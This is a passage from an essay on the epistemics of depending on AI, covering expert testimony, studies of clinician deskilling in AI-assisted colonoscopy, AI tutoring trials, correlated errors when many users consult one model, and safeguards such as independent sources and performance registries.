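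Scientists depend on each other too. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper from the early 1980s on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then examined over two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. No one person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If anybody knows the result, then either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it, and Hardwig leaves readers to choose between the two.

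So depending on AI isn't irrational just because it is a form of dependence. But Hardwig's layperson can at least ask whether an expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. *Testimony Without a Testifier*, a post on the blog sotto voce, argues that these checks work poorly on AI, which has no good or bad faith to assess. It adds that the chain of reliance seems to end with nobody who knows the claim is true.

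That is too pessimistic about the ibuprofen answer, because the chain of sources runs through the chatbot to the researchers who studied bleeding. A source in the middle of a chain can pass on knowledge without having it. The post describes Jennifer Lackey's example of Bertha, whose brain injury makes her believe that deer are horses but also makes her call them deer. Her neighbour can therefore learn from her that there is a deer on the trail.

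Hardwig also observes that a biased expert may fool a layperson, but other experts can test her arguments and detect the bias. This lets people rely on experts they cannot judge themselves. Depending on AI would be worse than depending on experts if it left fewer people able to check claims, or if it led everyone to make the same mistakes.

### Doctors before and after AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths in the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,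 in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the clinics introduced it. This is some reason to suspect that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because doctors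 who are used to it do worse without it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other criticisms, including that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. One of them, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, still fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main measure. Chance could explain that drop, but its size makes the result weaker evidence against a loss of skill. The other measure is more reassuring, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

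If the fall was real, lack of practice is unlikely to explain it, since nearly half of the colonoscopies after AI was introduced were still done without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Lapses of attention may be easier to correct than a forgotten skill.

A later trial in Norway is consistent with that explanation, but also with no loss at all. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.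 After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was not significantly different from their first.

The trial could have missed a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI, but that would not help a clinic that keeps using it.

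### Learning with AI

Experimenters can randomly assign people to use AI, but their experiments are usually too short to show an established skill declining. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, Americans practised fractions for a few minutes, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then did three problems without AI. Those who had used AI solved 71% of these problems, and the others solved 77%.

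The drop was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. Their pay also did not depend on correct answers, so some may have lost patience rather than ability.

Experiments on learning new material have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In another experiment, people who had studied with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who benefited were mainly people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains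 when they could no longer use it.

Results from trials of AI tutors in real courses are also mixed. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, in which some classes used Gemini in half of their maths lessons. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move the median pupil to the 60th percentile. But students did worse with an AI tutor built into their courses in a randomised university trial by Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026), cited by Li, Bray and colleagues in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026).

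The way teachers use AI may explain some of this. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and only about 2% of its messages gave a direct solution. Li and colleagues let lecturers design their own AI tools and measured a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in exams taken without AI. They attribute the gain to the lecturers' freedom to adapt the tools to their own classes. That is plausible, but their trial could not test it because no group had to use a standard chatbot.

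Making students work alone before using AI doesn't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor that they could use only after reading by themselves, or a tutor they could use throughout. Having a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and the students with unrestricted access did best. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that pupils who practised with an AI tutor seldom wrote to it, which may be why they gained about as much as pupils who used the same website without it.

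The benefits can also be uneven. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started out stronger gained more, and the published estimates imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. If that pattern is common, the pupils who are worst at spotting AI tutors' mistakes will also benefit least from using them.

Schools may not notice when pupils who use AI learn less. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils. After the pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought they were learning more. The pupils were not assigned to AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall in exam scores.

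These experiments mostly measured whether people could do a task alone, not whether they could tell a right AI answer from a wrong one. The two abilities are related, since a pupil who understands fractions is more likely to notice a wrong answer about them. But checking can be much easier than doing, so a person may lose some skill at solving problems and still be able to check solutions.

### When everyone asks the same model

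Suppose three friends of the woman who takes warfarin give her the same answer, and each got it from a source that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. How much she should trust their agreement depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes. The table compares the results for 1,000 questions when the friends use three sources with independent mistakes and when they use three copies of one model that always agree with each other.

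| Result | Independent sources | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 900 |
| Two right, one wrong | 243 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | 27 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 100 |

When the independent sources agree, they are wrong one time in 730. The copies always agree, and they are wrong one time in 10, as often as a single source. Agreement among three independent sources raises even odds to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, while agreement among three copies raises them only to 9 to 1. The 270 disagreements also show the friends that something needs checking, whereas the copies are wrong 100 times without warning.

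Real models fall between these extremes. If half of each source's mistakes came from a cause shared by all three, the three sources would still be unanimously wrong on about 50 questions in 1,000.

When people all depend on one model, they make the same mistakes and are less able to correct each other. Suppose 10,000 patients each ask a separate adviser who is right 90% of the time. About 1,000 of them get a wrong answer to any given question, and the other 9,000 can contradict them. If they all ask one model that is also right 90% of the time, everybody is right on nine questions out of ten and wrong on the tenth. The average number of mistakes is the same, but on the tenth question no patient has the right answer to offer the others.

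Human experts share mistakes as well. Until the 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, so a patient who asked for a second opinion would usually have heard the same thing. Doctors changed their minds after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. AI could make such mistakes more common, because a few companies' models answer questions for a very large number of people. It could also make them harder to correct if fewer people had the training to do what Marshall and Warren did.

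### Fewer people to check

Many of the people who could check AI's work in twenty years are students or junior researchers today. Mathematics is a useful early case because AI has changed it quickly. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the last couple of months.

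The 70% figure counts everyone whose probability of staying fell, whether from 90% to 85% or from 90% to 10%, so it does not show that 70% of young mathematicians will leave. The survey also did not track whether people left. It reached them through departmental email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so the most worried may have been the most likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, and opinions may have changed since.

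People who leave a university can still check proofs, and some may go on to check AI's work at a company. One respondent thought it just as plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because more would be needed to keep up with AI. Lean has also reduced the need for people to catch logical mistakes, although somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches the headline claim.

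Another respondent described a way that training could suffer even if nobody left. Their first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do that work now, but the respondent learned a lot from it and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. If supervisors give such tasks to AI, students may have fewer ways to become experts. The damage would take years to repair because training a research mathematician is slow.

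### Writing, calculators and unnecessary skills

People had similar fears about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful, and many teachers worried that pupils with pocket calculators would never learn arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI, and that there is only thin field evidence that they become less capable without it. It weighs the disputed Polish study, experience from aviation and some small or correlational findings against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

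This is a good reason not to assume the worst, but AI is less reliable than a calculator. A calculator gives the right answer to practically every sum entered correctly, so its user hardly needs to look out for mistakes. A chatbot may be right about one drug and wrong about the next, and its wrong answers can sound just as good as its right ones.

Some skills may also be worth losing. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28% to 34%, but her unaided rate falls to 22%. These figures are invented, though the first and last are close to the Polish ones. Her patients do better overall as long as the AI works more than half the time.

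That calculation assumes that she knows when the AI isn't working. If a software update made it miss one kind of growth, she might need her own skill to notice. People should therefore be slowest to give up the ability to notice failures, because without it they can't tell whether they need their other skills again.

Refusing good advice does harm too. With the same invented figures, a clinic would miss adenomas in six more patients out of every 100 on days when it switched off its AI to keep its doctors in practice, even if the doctors kept all their original skill. In Poland, frequent days without AI did not prevent the fall in detection, if the fall was real.

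### Conditions for depending on AI

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes understanding why a claim is true from getting it from a reliable source. Hila worries that reliable AI answers will give people less reason to understand claims for themselves, and that society will then produce less knowledge based on understanding. Hila proposes that people should understand the basis of a claim or, where they can't, keep assessing how reliable their sources are, and that they have a duty to do this in their own fields. Limiting the duty to one's own field is sensible, because a patient can then rely on a chatbot's track record, while a pharmacist is expected to understand a drug interaction. Hila also wants institutions to set norms for using language models, and organisations or legislators to impose binding rules.

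Other proposals concern the design of AI tools. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when asking for help cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once the help ended. The paper suggests designs that encourage a first attempt, delay help, give partial hints or prompt the user to reflect. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying *cognitive forcing*, techniques that make doctors think a case through themselves. Designers should test these ideas before adopting them widely, since the students in Fischer's experiment learned less when they had to read first.

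One mathematician who answered the survey wanted supervisors to keep giving students small projects that AI could do. The mathematician also wanted journals to refuse a paper unless an author could submit a video lecture explaining it, so that at least one person would understand each published proof.

None of this prevents shared error. Goldman argues that agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent, which implies that people need some sources that do not rely on the same model. A pharmacist who looks up the interaction in an official reference book would be such a source, provided the book's editors had not relied on that model.

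People also need a way to notice when AI, or their own judgement, has got worse. Reynolds raises the same concern when he asks whether a good record on one task carries over to another. In Norway, clinics report colonoscopies to a national registry, Gastronet, which records how often each doctor finds a growth of at least 5 mm, so a decline can show up even if the doctor hasn't noticed it. People at home who ask a chatbot about their medicines have nothing comparable.
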